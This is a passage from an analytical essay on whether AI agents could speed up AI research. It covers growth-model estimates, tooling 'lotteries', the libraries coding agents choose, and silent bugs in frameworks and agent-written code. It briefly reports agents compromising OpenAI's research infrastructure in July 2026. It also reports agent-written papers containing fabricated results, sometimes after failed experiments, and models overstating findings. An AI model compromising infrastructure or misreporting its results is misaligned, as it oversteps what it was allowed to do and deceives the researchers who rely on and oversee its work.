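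They then lower their estimate of $r$ to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the measured progress while computing power was growing fast, whereas in their scenario it stays fixed. Halving $r$ has the same effect on the loop as setting the labour exponent $a$ to 0.5, the value in the worked examples. The new range is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale, so by their own numbers the loop could easily accelerate or slow down. They call an acceleration "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident.

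The answer depends on the upward adjustments, which are the least well measured part of the estimate. Without them, the 1.4 for image recognition would fall to 0.7 on fixed hardware, and the loop would fade. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which put $b$ at about 1, would give 0.5. To get above 1, better software would have to make each AI researcher more capable, as well as let a company run more copies of it. That seems plausible, since people value a new model mainly for what it can do that the old one couldn't. But no one has measured how many extra copies a more capable AI researcher is worth.

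Training time could also slow progress. A frontier model can take months to train, and if each round of improvement needs a new one, progress can't double every few days. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. They could also improve the tools and prompts around a model without retraining it. Experiments may be limited by a shortage of computing, but Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because some algorithms, like the Transformer, help mainly at large scale. Still, the two replies suggest that these limits would be more likely to delay an acceleration than to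 prevent one.

### Lossy self-improvement

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, expects something much less dramatic. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and that 2026 will feel like a huge step, but he denies that this leads to a runaway loop. He argues that such a loop would require models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to produce a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency along the way. He expects friction to break all three assumptions.

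One source of friction is that agents can automate only too narrow a part of research. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but that doesn't guarantee people will find the model more useful. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after its main training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. Agents do well at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He also recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people had high hopes for automated machine learning, which searched for better settings and architectures, but it never changed his job.

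In the growth equation, a tool's narrowness limits how much it can speed up labour, as in Amdahl's law. Lambert describes infrastructure gains this way, as fixed improvements in how fast and how widely researchers can experiment.

Anthropic's answer accepts most of Lambert's premise. It says that ideas like the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, people would spend their time setting direction, a small share of the work, while Claude did everything else. If that share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a labour speedup of up to 20x. With $a$ at 0.5, research input would rise about 4.5-fold, which would eventually put software about 16 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is still a level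 effect, so Lambert could be right about the shape of the curve while badly underestimating how much the effect matters.

Anthropic also has some evidence that judgment is improving. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the human had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. Because the first set included only moments when the human had chosen poorly, the rise in the win rate supports Anthropic's reply better than the 64% itself does, though the rise still relies on Claude as a judge.

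Lambert's second source of friction is the limit on how many agents can usefully work at once. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people have to supervise them. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, he says, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Eth and Davidson's projections leave out duplicated work and assume that twice as many copies do twice as much. If doubling the copies added only 60% more useful work, $t$ would fall from 1 to about 0.7, and an $r$ of 1.4 would no longer be quite enough to make the loop speed up, even if labour were the only input.

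Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet settle the matter. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation averaged 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, a level at which Lambert agrees the gains are large. In a more ambitious test, Anthropic had agents work in parallel and share their findings on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. So parallel agents can make good use of each other's findings when there is a clear score to improve. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the kind of loss Lambert has in mind.

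He also appeals to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Eth and Davidson's $b$ already measures this effect, so the disagreement is about how large $b$ is, which Lambert does not estimate.

His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" is hard to check because it depends on the measure. Progress has been far from linear in the length of software tasks that models can complete. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. Anthropic says the trend across models has sped up, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, but growth among its three examples slowed from 22-fold in the first year to 8-fold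 in the second. Zinner notes that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found a faster pace but no clear sign of continuous acceleration in its benchmark index.

The last source of friction is that people decide who gets computing power. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but he doubts that any company will let AI systems use billions of dollars of chips from start to finish without supervision. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that the friction can be larger when agents misbehave. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its most advanced class of models, called Astra,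 because they might have dangerous hacking abilities, and the computing researchers gave those models fell by a further 59% in a week. Reinforcement learning on other models expanded enough to offset about 85% of that drop, but for a time the restrictions held back work on the newest models, which a feedback loop depends on.

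## How tools steer which ideas get tried

Earlier tools also changed the direction of research. Researchers tend to pursue ideas that their software and chips handle well, so a framework could have strongly influenced which kinds of network people spent ten years improving while barely changing the pace of progress. The records behind P2 cannot show such an influence, because Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and their data don't include approaches that people dropped for running too slowly.

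### Neural networks before GPUs

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available software and hardware rather than because it is better than the alternatives. When programming tools are responsible, the effect is a software lottery.

Hooker's main example is the neural network, which lost the hardware lottery for about three decades. By her dating, researchers had published a form of backpropagation by 1963. They reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and by 1989 they were using it to train convolutional networks, which later dominated image recognition. But they had to run everything on ordinary processors (CPUs), which mostly execute one instruction after another and fetch data through a single channel to memory. Training a deep network consists largely of multiplying big matrices, which can be split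 into many small calculations done at once. CPUs could do little of this in parallel, so networks with many layers were impractical to train. Small networks performed poorly, and many people took that as evidence against the whole approach.

GPUs, which engineers designed for video games and animation, do many small calculations at once. Researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference GPUs made with two papers. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

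Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master LISP or Prolog, languages suited to logical expressions and so to the rule-based AI of the time. Neural networks were awkward to write in either, so most people who worked on them used low-level languages such as C++. Good software for neural networks, including Torch, the ancestor of PyTorch, appeared only in the 2000s.

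Hooker admits that nobody can rerun history with different hardware. Neural networks also needed large collections of labelled images, which did not exist in 1989, so better chips alone might not have prevented the thirty-year delay. Still, the case complicates P2. Software for programming GPUs was one of the earlier tooling shifts, and the boom that started with AlexNet depended on it. So at least one earlier tool contributed to a visible jump by making a neglected idea practical, which matters more than the coding hours it saved.

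### What frameworks make expensive

Frameworks mainly made the usual kinds of neural networks easy to write. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Google researchers Barham and Isard describe how this affected their work on capsule networks, an unusual image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They argue that systems researchers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

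Frameworks rely on a small set of kernels that experts have tuned by hand for each chip. The main operation in a capsule network matches none of them. It ran reasonably well on a CPU, but Barham and Isard could not easily make it fast on a GPU or TPU. Some compilers could generate new kernels automatically, but after an hour of searching for an ordinary convolution kernel, the result was 8 times slower than it should have been. One compiler beat a hand-written capsule kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full program contains many kernels. The best workaround was to build the operation from standard kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

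Slow code can make a good idea look bad, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a team tunes its designs by random search and has enough compute for 40 training runs of an ordinary design. If an unusual design runs 8 times slower, the same compute allows only five. The chance that at least one run lands in the best 5% of settings is then 87% for the ordinary design and 23% for the unusual one. The unusual design will probably lose the comparison even if its best version is just as good.

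The problem also perpetuates itself. Barham and Isard wanted to label the dimensions of their data by name ("height", "channel") instead of by position, which makes code easier to read and reuse. Language designers had trouble adding this because the fast kernels required data in a fixed order. Kernel developers had little reason to support named dimensions because every language already called kernels by position.

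Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, with Hooker among them, measured what breaks when code moves to a different chip. For each of three frameworks they took the 20 most-used functions and a random sample of the rest, 63 to 65 functions in all, and ran the framework's own tests on a GPU and on a TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed some or all of their tests:

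| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular PyTorch functions were no less likely to fail, with 46% of the 20 most-used failing on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81.4% were more than 10 times slower on the TPU. By contrast, 91.8% of functions in JAX, a newer framework that Google designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU.

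In practice, a researcher who chose PyTorch had also chosen GPUs, and moving to TPUs would probably have meant rewriting the project in JAX. The slowdowns may overstate the problem, since many of the tests take under a millisecond on a GPU and fixed start-up time on the TPU could account for much of the difference. The software versions tested date from 2022 and 2023, so today's failure rates may be lower. But the rates on the A100, a more advanced GPU, were within a percentage point or two of those on the older GPU.

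### How AI coding assistance could narrow choice

Language models learn to write code from existing code, most of which uses a few popular languages and libraries. The worry is that models will suggest those libraries, programmers will accept the suggestions, and the next models will learn from the resulting code.

Coding models narrow the choice of libraries only if they suggest popular libraries more often than existing code uses them, and programmers follow those suggestions. Suppose 70% of existing code for some job uses library A and 30% uses library B. A model that suggests A 70% of the time would leave the balance unchanged. If the model instead suggests A 90% of the time, and half of all new code follows its suggestions while the rest keeps the old split, 80% of new code uses A. A later model that learns mainly from this newer code, and overrepresents A in the same way, will push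 the share higher still.

There is good evidence that AI models, at least older ones, use Python even more than its popularity would suggest. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they set programming tasks without naming a language, Python accounted for 90–97% of the solutions, far more than its share of public code. They also asked for the initial code for five projects where speed or memory control makes Python a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language built for this kind of work. When asked which language was best for each project, the models usually named a different one from the one they went on to use.

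Twist and colleagues' results for libraries are less clear. The models used pandas, a long-established library for tables, in 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer rival whose popularity is growing faster. They also used NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did without it. The prompt asked for an external library, which would encourage unnecessary imports, but other wordings gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across 525 tasks, which Twist and colleagues also see as a lack of diversity. But the reference solutions used only 34, so this figure doesn't show any narrowing.

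In one of their tests, which asked models to start a deep learning project, six of the eight models used TensorFlow in at least three quarters of their answers, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time. PyTorch had been the most-used library at the major conferences since 2019, so the models were reproducing older habits. Researchers did not return to TensorFlow. Edward Yang notes in *PyTorch: a reference language* (2026), a post on the PyTorch developers' site, that PyTorch is still often called the field's common language. People who already know what they want can ask for it, so the loop is probably stronger among beginners than among AI researchers.

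Even an expert who asks for an unusual tool may get worse help with it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got 79.8% right on the first try in Python, but 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Most failures in the rare languages were programs that did not compile. In separate tests with coding agents, projects built on mainstream tools typically ran after one or two rounds of correction, while projects built on niche tools often needed five to ten.

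The penalty shrank quickly for moderately popular languages. GPT-4o-mini solved 42% of the puzzles in Python and 24% in Rust, whereas DeepSeek-V3 solved 80% and 71%. However, Rust is no longer rare, and all these models are well behind those of late 2026. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate AI's influence from advantages that popular languages already had.

### Agents in real projects

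A model answering an isolated question can draw only on its training, while an agent can also look at the project it is working on. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that five coding agents proposed to 1,832 public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, many more than the earlier experiments would suggest, but only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project did not already have.

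The two findings are consistent if agents mostly use the libraries already in a project, because the variety then comes from the people who chose those libraries. Amplifying's *How AI coding agents choose your stack* also reports that Claude Code has built-in instructions to follow a project's conventions and use its existing libraries. An agent that works this way would not push a PyTorch laboratory towards TensorFlow or introduce anyone to a promising new library.

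Agents have more freedom in new projects. Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of programming tools, has measured what Claude Code picks when a request does not name a tool. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026) found that it often wrote its own code instead of picking a product. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, custom code rose from 11% of picks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% for the newer Claude Fable 5. When asked to add caching, which stores results for reuse, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 57% of cases.

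When a tool was hard to replace with a little code, Fable 5 almost always picked the same one. It chose GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases software, in all 55 relevant cases, and the payment company Stripe in all 21 relevant cases. These were web development projects, and machine learning research may differ. If the pattern carried over, agents would freely rewrite small helper libraries, while almost everyone would keep using the same underlying framework.

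Code itself has not become noticeably more uniform. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026, with agent activity detected in the last period. Similarity between functions fell significantly in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones. The study compared functions within projects, so it does not show whether different projects are becoming more alike. Long-lived projects also have established structures that would slow any change.

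### Same libraries, different ideas

Researchers who use the same library can still pursue different ideas. With the same PyTorch imports, one person can test sparse attention while another tests a model with no attention. A shared library narrows the range of ideas researchers try only when an idea needs something the library does badly, as with capsule networks.

There is less evidence on ideas, and most of it concerns other sciences. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a 2024 preprint, covers 41.3 million papers across the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. As a group, however, their work covered a narrower range of topics and moved towards areas with plenty of data. The comparison does not prove that AI caused these differences,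 since more productive scientists may have adopted it sooner. The papers also span several eras of AI, long before coding agents, and much of the AI in them was used to analyse data.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited on average, with the strongest results where researchers adapted AI to their field instead of just importing it. This can be consistent with the narrowing, because a hundred papers could each combine a method and a dataset that nobody had combined before and still all be about the same few topics. Neither study can isolate the effect of AI coding help, because published papers rarely show whether it was used.

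For AI research, the closest evidence is indirect because it concerns agents that choose the ideas themselves. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' opening hypotheses resembled the human authors' first ones, and Epoch AI's office tests found that models reused existing ideas. When a researcher chooses the idea and hands over only the programming, the agent would not limit the variety of ideas in the same way, unless it makes familiar ideas much easier to test than unusual ones.

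### When leaving the popular stack gets cheap

Agents could also make strange ideas easier to try. Many unusual designs fail because they lack a fast kernel, and writing kernels used to take scarce experts weeks. In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) describe the change in their own group at Stanford. In 2025 they wanted to write a megakernel, a single GPU program that does the work of many separate kernels. It was too complicated to keep in their heads, so they first built a library to hide the details, then spent a couple of months fixing errors. In 2026 they used agents to build another megakernel without the library.

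*SEIS* (2026) describes agents that started from an existing program for running language models, wrote new kernels for low-precision arithmetic, merged separate operations and added a way of generating several tokens at a time. At Meta, an agent system called KernelEvolve cut kernel development from weeks to hours and sped up training on the company's own chips by more than 25%, according to the newsletter writer maderix in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* Company-designed chips are where one would expect the popular stack to work worst.

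In the earlier example, an unusual design ran 8 times slower than an ordinary one and got five runs. If an agent can write a kernel that makes it only twice as slow, the same compute budget allows 20 runs, and the chance of finding one of the best settings rises from 23% to 64%. The design would still be at a disadvantage, but the test would be much fairer.

Experts still do much of the work. Sul and Ré had to specify which low-level instructions to use, and their agents could not write a megakernel from a single request. They call themselves a biased sample because they already knew the subject deeply. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only a quarter of the inference and serving tasks delegated to them in the autumn, and such tasks often involve this kind of code. Leaving the popular stack may remain difficult for a researcher who has never written a kernel.

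Easy porting can also lead people towards a popular stack. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved a C compiler, along with the proofs that it is correct, from the proof system Rocq to Lean in six weeks. An agent running Astra then had 24 hours to improve each version, and it produced 106 variants that passed every check in Lean and 40 in Rocq. That difference gives people a reason to leave Rocq, even for projects it suits well. An agent running Kimi made only trivial changes in either system, so the advantage depended on the model as well as the language.

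### Do agents still need compilers?

Machine learning compilers translate a high-level description of a model into fast code for a particular chip. Late in 2026, compiler developers began asking whether agents had made compilers unnecessary, since an agent can write the fast code itself. A compiler makes some operations easy and others slow, so the answer affects how much tools still steer which ideas get tried.

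In June, Apache TVM (2026), the project behind an open-source machine learning compiler, argued that languages that hide the chip's details work well for established kernels on mature hardware. It also released TIRx, a language that leaves more of those details to the programmer, and now presents it as a base for kernels written by experts and by agents. In a November post that Barber (2026) quotes in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, the project defends keeping a small shared compiler. It argues that optimising a kernel is a long search in which every step costs money and time. A shared foundation saves each agent from rebuilding the same tools, and it can automatically check for errors in memory access and synchronisation. The post also imagines a future compiler that no longer compiles anything but still helps agents understand and verify programs.

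When the company Together built an agent-based compiler, agents that worked directly on source code eventually produced faster programs than agents that worked on an intermediate representation. Most compilers first translate a program into this simplified form because it is easier to analyse. Together had expected it to help agents, which were spending about 20% of their time reading source files, but it could not express some of the best optimisations. Giving agents existing expertise also led to worse results. Agents with access to a knowledge hub achieved speedups 25–31% lower than those without it in the same time, and a set of strategies written by experts did worse than an instruction to make the program as fast as possible.

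Barber, who works at Meta, thinks compilers are breaking into parts instead of disappearing, with measurement and checking becoming more valuable than before and automatic optimizations less so. For example, Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels, used to merge a multiplication and a following addition into a single operation, which is faster but rounds differently. Engineers at OpenAI used Codex to help remove such hidden rules and wrote the merged operation explicitly in the kernels that needed it. This makes it easier for an agent to see the effect of a change. Barber declines to name a winner because agents are changing so quickly.

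Together's result is more encouraging for unusual ideas, since agents that can bypass the compiler's simplified form are less limited by what its designers anticipated. TVM's approach would keep a common layer, but one low enough to rule out much less than a fixed set of kernels does. Both approaches need a way to check the result.

### Tests decide where agents can go

Sul and Ré kept their tests, reference programs and numerical tolerances when they gave up their library. They argue that a layer of software can be removed only once there are checks like these that can outlast it. Haidar (2026) argues more broadly in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* that coding agents benefit from the tools programmers built over decades to record, test and release their work. The Rocq proofs similarly made it possible to check the move to Lean.

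So agents make leaving the popular stack easiest where good tests already exist from earlier tools. Even the big frameworks lack tests for some functions. Mince and colleagues sampled about 70 functions per framework, and 12 or 13 in each sample had no test in the framework's public test suite. An agent porting one of those functions would have to work out for itself what counts as correct.

A new idea may have no tests, but it often has a slow version that a faster one can be checked against. Barham and Isard's capsule operation ran on a CPU, so an agent could have written a GPU kernel and compared the two outputs. Yang recommends keeping plain PyTorch code for this kind of comparison. The comparison helps when someone can already express an idea simply and only needs it to run faster, but it doesn't test whether the idea is good.

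Leaving a shared library also has drawbacks for other teams. Teams that use the same library all benefit when one of them finds a fault, but Sul and Ré point out that ten teams with their own megakernels have ten separate sets of problems. Ideas may also spread more slowly, which matters because imported ideas supplied more than half of the gain in the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents could help by translating ideas from one team's code to another's, but each translation would need its own check.

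### Why a narrower search can look like a speedup

Concentrating on what current tools do well is often productive, which is why *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged. Progress after AlexNet was rapid partly because so many researchers worked on networks that ran well on GPUs, but the same concentration may have delayed ideas that ran poorly on them.

The early gain can be misleading. Suppose a field spends 90% of its research effort on the established design, which becomes three times as efficient each year. The other 10% goes to long shots, which have a one-in-ten chance each year of producing a new design that is ten times as efficient. On average, the long shots multiply efficiency by $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26, a year, so the field's efficiency grows about 3.8x a year.

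Suppose coding agents work so well on the established design that everyone moves to it. To isolate the effect of the move, assume the agents add nothing else. The established design gets 11% more effort, and its efficiency grows 3.4x a year instead of 3x. On a logarithmic scale that is 11% faster, a bigger gain than the 7.5% from the framework in the earlier example. But nobody works on the long shots anymore, so the field's average progress falls from 3.8x a year to 3.4x. If ideas for the established design also get harder to find, the 11% gain will fade too.

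The numbers in the example are invented, but rare changes of design can realistically bring large gains, since much of the measured progress in language models came from the move to the Transformer. Agents could equally have the opposite effect if researchers spent the time they saved on long shots. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from a trend line for some time. In the example, there is a 73% chance that the long shots would have produced nothing in the first three years, in which case anyone comparing progress before and after the agents arrived would see only the gain.

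## Hidden errors in frameworks and in AI-written research code

Writing code faster saves time only if the code does what the researcher thinks it does. Frameworks and coding agents both hide details from their users and sometimes get those details wrong, but their errors spread differently, and people find and fix them differently. These differences give another way to test P3, and they affect how much of the time saved on writing is lost to checking.

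### Leaky abstractions and silent errors

Joel Spolsky popularised the idea of a leaky abstraction in his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). An abstraction is a simple interface to something complicated, and it is leaky when the details it hides still affect the result. His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers data complete and in order, although it runs on top of IP, which may lose or reorder it. TCP checks what has arrived and requests the missing pieces again. Programmers can ignore IP until the network is overloaded, when its failures show up as very slow connections. Spolsky thinks all non-trivial abstractions are leaky to some degree.

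He also argued that when a tool generates faulty code, users can fix it only if they understand what the tool was hiding, so these tools save time on working but not on learning.

Automatic differentiation is a leaky abstraction too, as Karpathy argued about backpropagation in his 2016 essay *Yes you should understand backprop*. In the two-parameter network from earlier, which predicts $\theta_2 \tanh(\theta_1 x)$, suppose both parameters are 1, $x$ is 5 and the right answer is −1. The prediction is about 1, so the squared error is about 4. The framework correctly calculates a gradient of about 4 for $\theta_2$, but only about 0.004 for $\theta_1$, because the tanh curve is almost flat at 5. So $\theta_1$ barely moves, even when the prediction is far off. Someone who had never seen the formula would notice only that the network learns slowly.

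In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Karpathy wrote that training "fails silently". A silent error in code produces plausible but wrong results without an error message. For example, a researcher might mirror half the training photos but forget to mirror the matching labels. The network can still do well by learning to recognise mirrored photos and flip its answers. Or the researcher might mistakenly cap the loss instead of the size of the gradients, so that training ignores the most unusual examples.

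Karpathy recommends building up from a simple model and testing each addition. One test is to compare the loss before training with its theoretical value, which is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, for a ten-class classifier with no information. Another is to train on two examples until the loss reaches its minimum. These checks take time even when a person or an AI tool wrote the code quickly.

### The same random numbers in every worker

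One well-known silent error came from combining PyTorch and NumPy code that was correct in each part. Researchers often crop each training photo at random so that the network sees more variety. Many wrote the cropping code with NumPy's random number generator and had PyTorch prepare the photos in several parallel processes, called workers.

A random number generator calculates each number from a stored internal state, so two generators in the same state produce the same sequence. PyTorch usually created worker processes by copying the main process, including the state of NumPy's generator. It gave each worker a fresh seed for PyTorch's own generator but not for NumPy's, so all the workers drew the same NumPy numbers. PyTorch also discarded the workers after each pass through the data and made new copies from the main process, whose NumPy state had not changed, so the next pass repeated the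 same numbers.

The release notes for PyTorch 1.9 compare the random numbers that four items received from two workers before and after the fix:

| Item | Old version, pass 1 | Old version, pass 2 | New version, pass 1 | New version, pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 | 340 | 8715 | 1374 |
| 1 | 7512 | 7512 | 5555 | 996 |
| 2 | 340 | 340 | 6379 | 143 |
| 3 | 7512 | 7512 | 1432 | 3507 |

With four workers and 90 passes, a researcher would get 1/360 as many distinct random draws as expected, yet training looked normal. If the program also shuffled the photos, the repeated crops fell on different photos in each pass, which limited the damage. The effect on accuracy ranged from minimal to severe.

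PyTorch's developers knew about the problem for years. The forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?* dates from around version 0.3 (winter 2017–18). A reply there explained that copying a process duplicates NumPy's random state and pointed to an option for setting the seed by hand. Few users did so. Tanel Pärnamaa publicised the error in April 2021 after scanning public code. It appeared in over 95% of the projects that used NumPy's generator with parallel loading and were simple enough to analyse, including PyTorch's own tutorial. Version 1.9 corrected the default that June.

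The correction itself had to be revised because it had dropped support for older versions of NumPy. The obvious alternative, giving NumPy the same seed as Python's built-in generator, would have made the two produce identical sequences because they use the same algorithm. PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* instead added a small function to derive a separate seed. The developers noted that this did not cover other libraries with their own random number generators.

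### Averaging the averages

A second error affected the training of language models. Processing a large batch of texts at once takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters only at the end. Users expected eight pieces of two texts to give the same result, apart from rounding, as one batch of sixteen.

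Internally, the code calculated the average loss per token in each piece and then averaged those averages. This is correct only if every piece contains the same number of tokens. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 10 tokens with an average loss of 4. The true average is 240/110, or about 2.18, but the code would report 3. It would also give each token in the short piece ten times as much influence on the gradient as each token in the long one.

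Training loss was higher when people split a batch into more pieces, and one popular explanation was rounding error. To test this, Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning language models, trained on the same sixteen texts split in different ways. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) reports that the loss curves matched once the company removed the division by the number of tokens, so the denominator caused the higher loss. Rounding did cause a small difference in the trained parameters.

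A researcher had reported the error in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024, when Unsloth released a fix. Within days, Unsloth was working with Hugging Face to fix it in Transformers, a library many people use to train language models. Unsloth offers a proof that the error always raises the loss, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. If the long piece in the example had an average loss of 4 and the short one 2, the true average would be about 3.82, and the reported 3 would be too low.

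### One repair or many

A framework has a more or less fixed specification, so people can usually agree on what counts as an error. Even so, both errors had defenders. *The quest for prng*, a blog post, argues that the repeated random numbers were a feature. One commenter in the Hacker News thread on *Bugs in LLM Training* said much the same about gradient accumulation, because the old code gave equal weight to every example rather than to every token. But the old code did this only when each piece of the batch contained one example. Users had asked for the equivalent of a full batch, and a test could show that they were not getting it.

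The only specification for AI-written code is the researcher's request, which the model may misread. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes an analysis that sorted 333 bugs in Python code from older coding models into ten patterns, one of which was misinterpretation. When a researcher asks for "the average loss", a model may reasonably choose the average per token, per text or per piece, and there is no manual to check for which one the researcher meant.

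Repairs also differ in how many people they reach. PyTorch 1.9 corrected the NumPy error for every project that upgraded, so nobody had to find it project by project. The security company Trail of Bits published a rule, *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, that scans any project and warns about this use of NumPy. The rule works because thousands of people made the same mistake in almost the same way.

Repairing the gradient accumulation error took longer because Transformers keeps separate code for each model, so fixing one doesn't automatically fix the others. In January 2025, Unsloth (2025) listed Llama 3.2 Vision as a model that had not received its own fix. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected a related error. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a text of 500 tokens gives at most 499 predictions, but the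 program could count 500. Counting 500 makes the loss about 0.2% too low, and the same error makes it 10% too low for texts of ten tokens. Hugging Face now documents how the program counts, so later developers can test their code against that description.

When a thousand researchers ask an agent for a data loader, they get a thousand different programs. If 2% contain a serious error, fixing one leaves nineteen others, in different forms and in unrelated projects. The errors are not fully independent, though, because models learn from public code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested older models on completing single lines where programmers had made mistakes, and found them about as likely to write a buggy line as a correct one. If a model learned to load data from code written before 2021, nearly every relevant example would have contained the NumPy error, though its training data may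 also include the many warnings published since.

Errors scattered across separately written code are easier to catch than errors in a shared framework, but only if somebody repeats the experiment. Two teams that test sparse attention with the same faulty framework may agree on the wrong answer. If each team's agent writes its own code, their errors will usually differ, and the disagreement gives them a reason to look for the cause.

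### How often AI-written research code goes wrong

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier studies, concludes that bugs are widespread in such code. The most commonly reported are functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. The survey also finds that people still need to fix some errors that depend on specialist knowledge.

*Deep-Bench* (2025) found that machine learning code written by language models had more mismatched array dimensions than code written by people, while logic errors and misuse of library functions were common in both. In one example, GPT-4o called `torch.idct`, a PyTorch function that does not exist.

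Many of these errors make the program crash, and an agent that runs its code can read the error message and try again. Suppose a program starts with ten errors, nine of which cause crashes. If the agent fixes all nine, the number of errors falls by 90%, but the silent error is still as dangerous as before. It may be more dangerous, because a researcher who sees the program run cleanly has less reason to read the code.

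*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) comes closer to measuring silent errors, because it examined whole papers written by agents. Its results, published in May, cover Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code:

| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Experiments did not match the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |

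The agents went wrong in different ways. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per paper on average, more than it could carry out. Codex planned 5.7 and often presented its work as a pilot study. Fabricated results were the most serious problem. They appeared in about a third of Claude Code's papers, sometimes after an experiment had failed, and in fewer than one in ten of Codex's. Experimental rigour was the weakest area for all three agents.

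A fabricated number is a silent error, since nothing crashes and the result looks reasonable. But these rates are for entire papers that agents produced largely on their own, so they overstate the risk for a researcher who delegates one function and reads the logs. Agents have also improved since the spring, although Epoch AI found in October that newer models still overstated their results when writing them up. The rates also have no human baseline, and the NumPy error shows that silent mistakes can be common in code that people wrote.

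### A setting that did nothing

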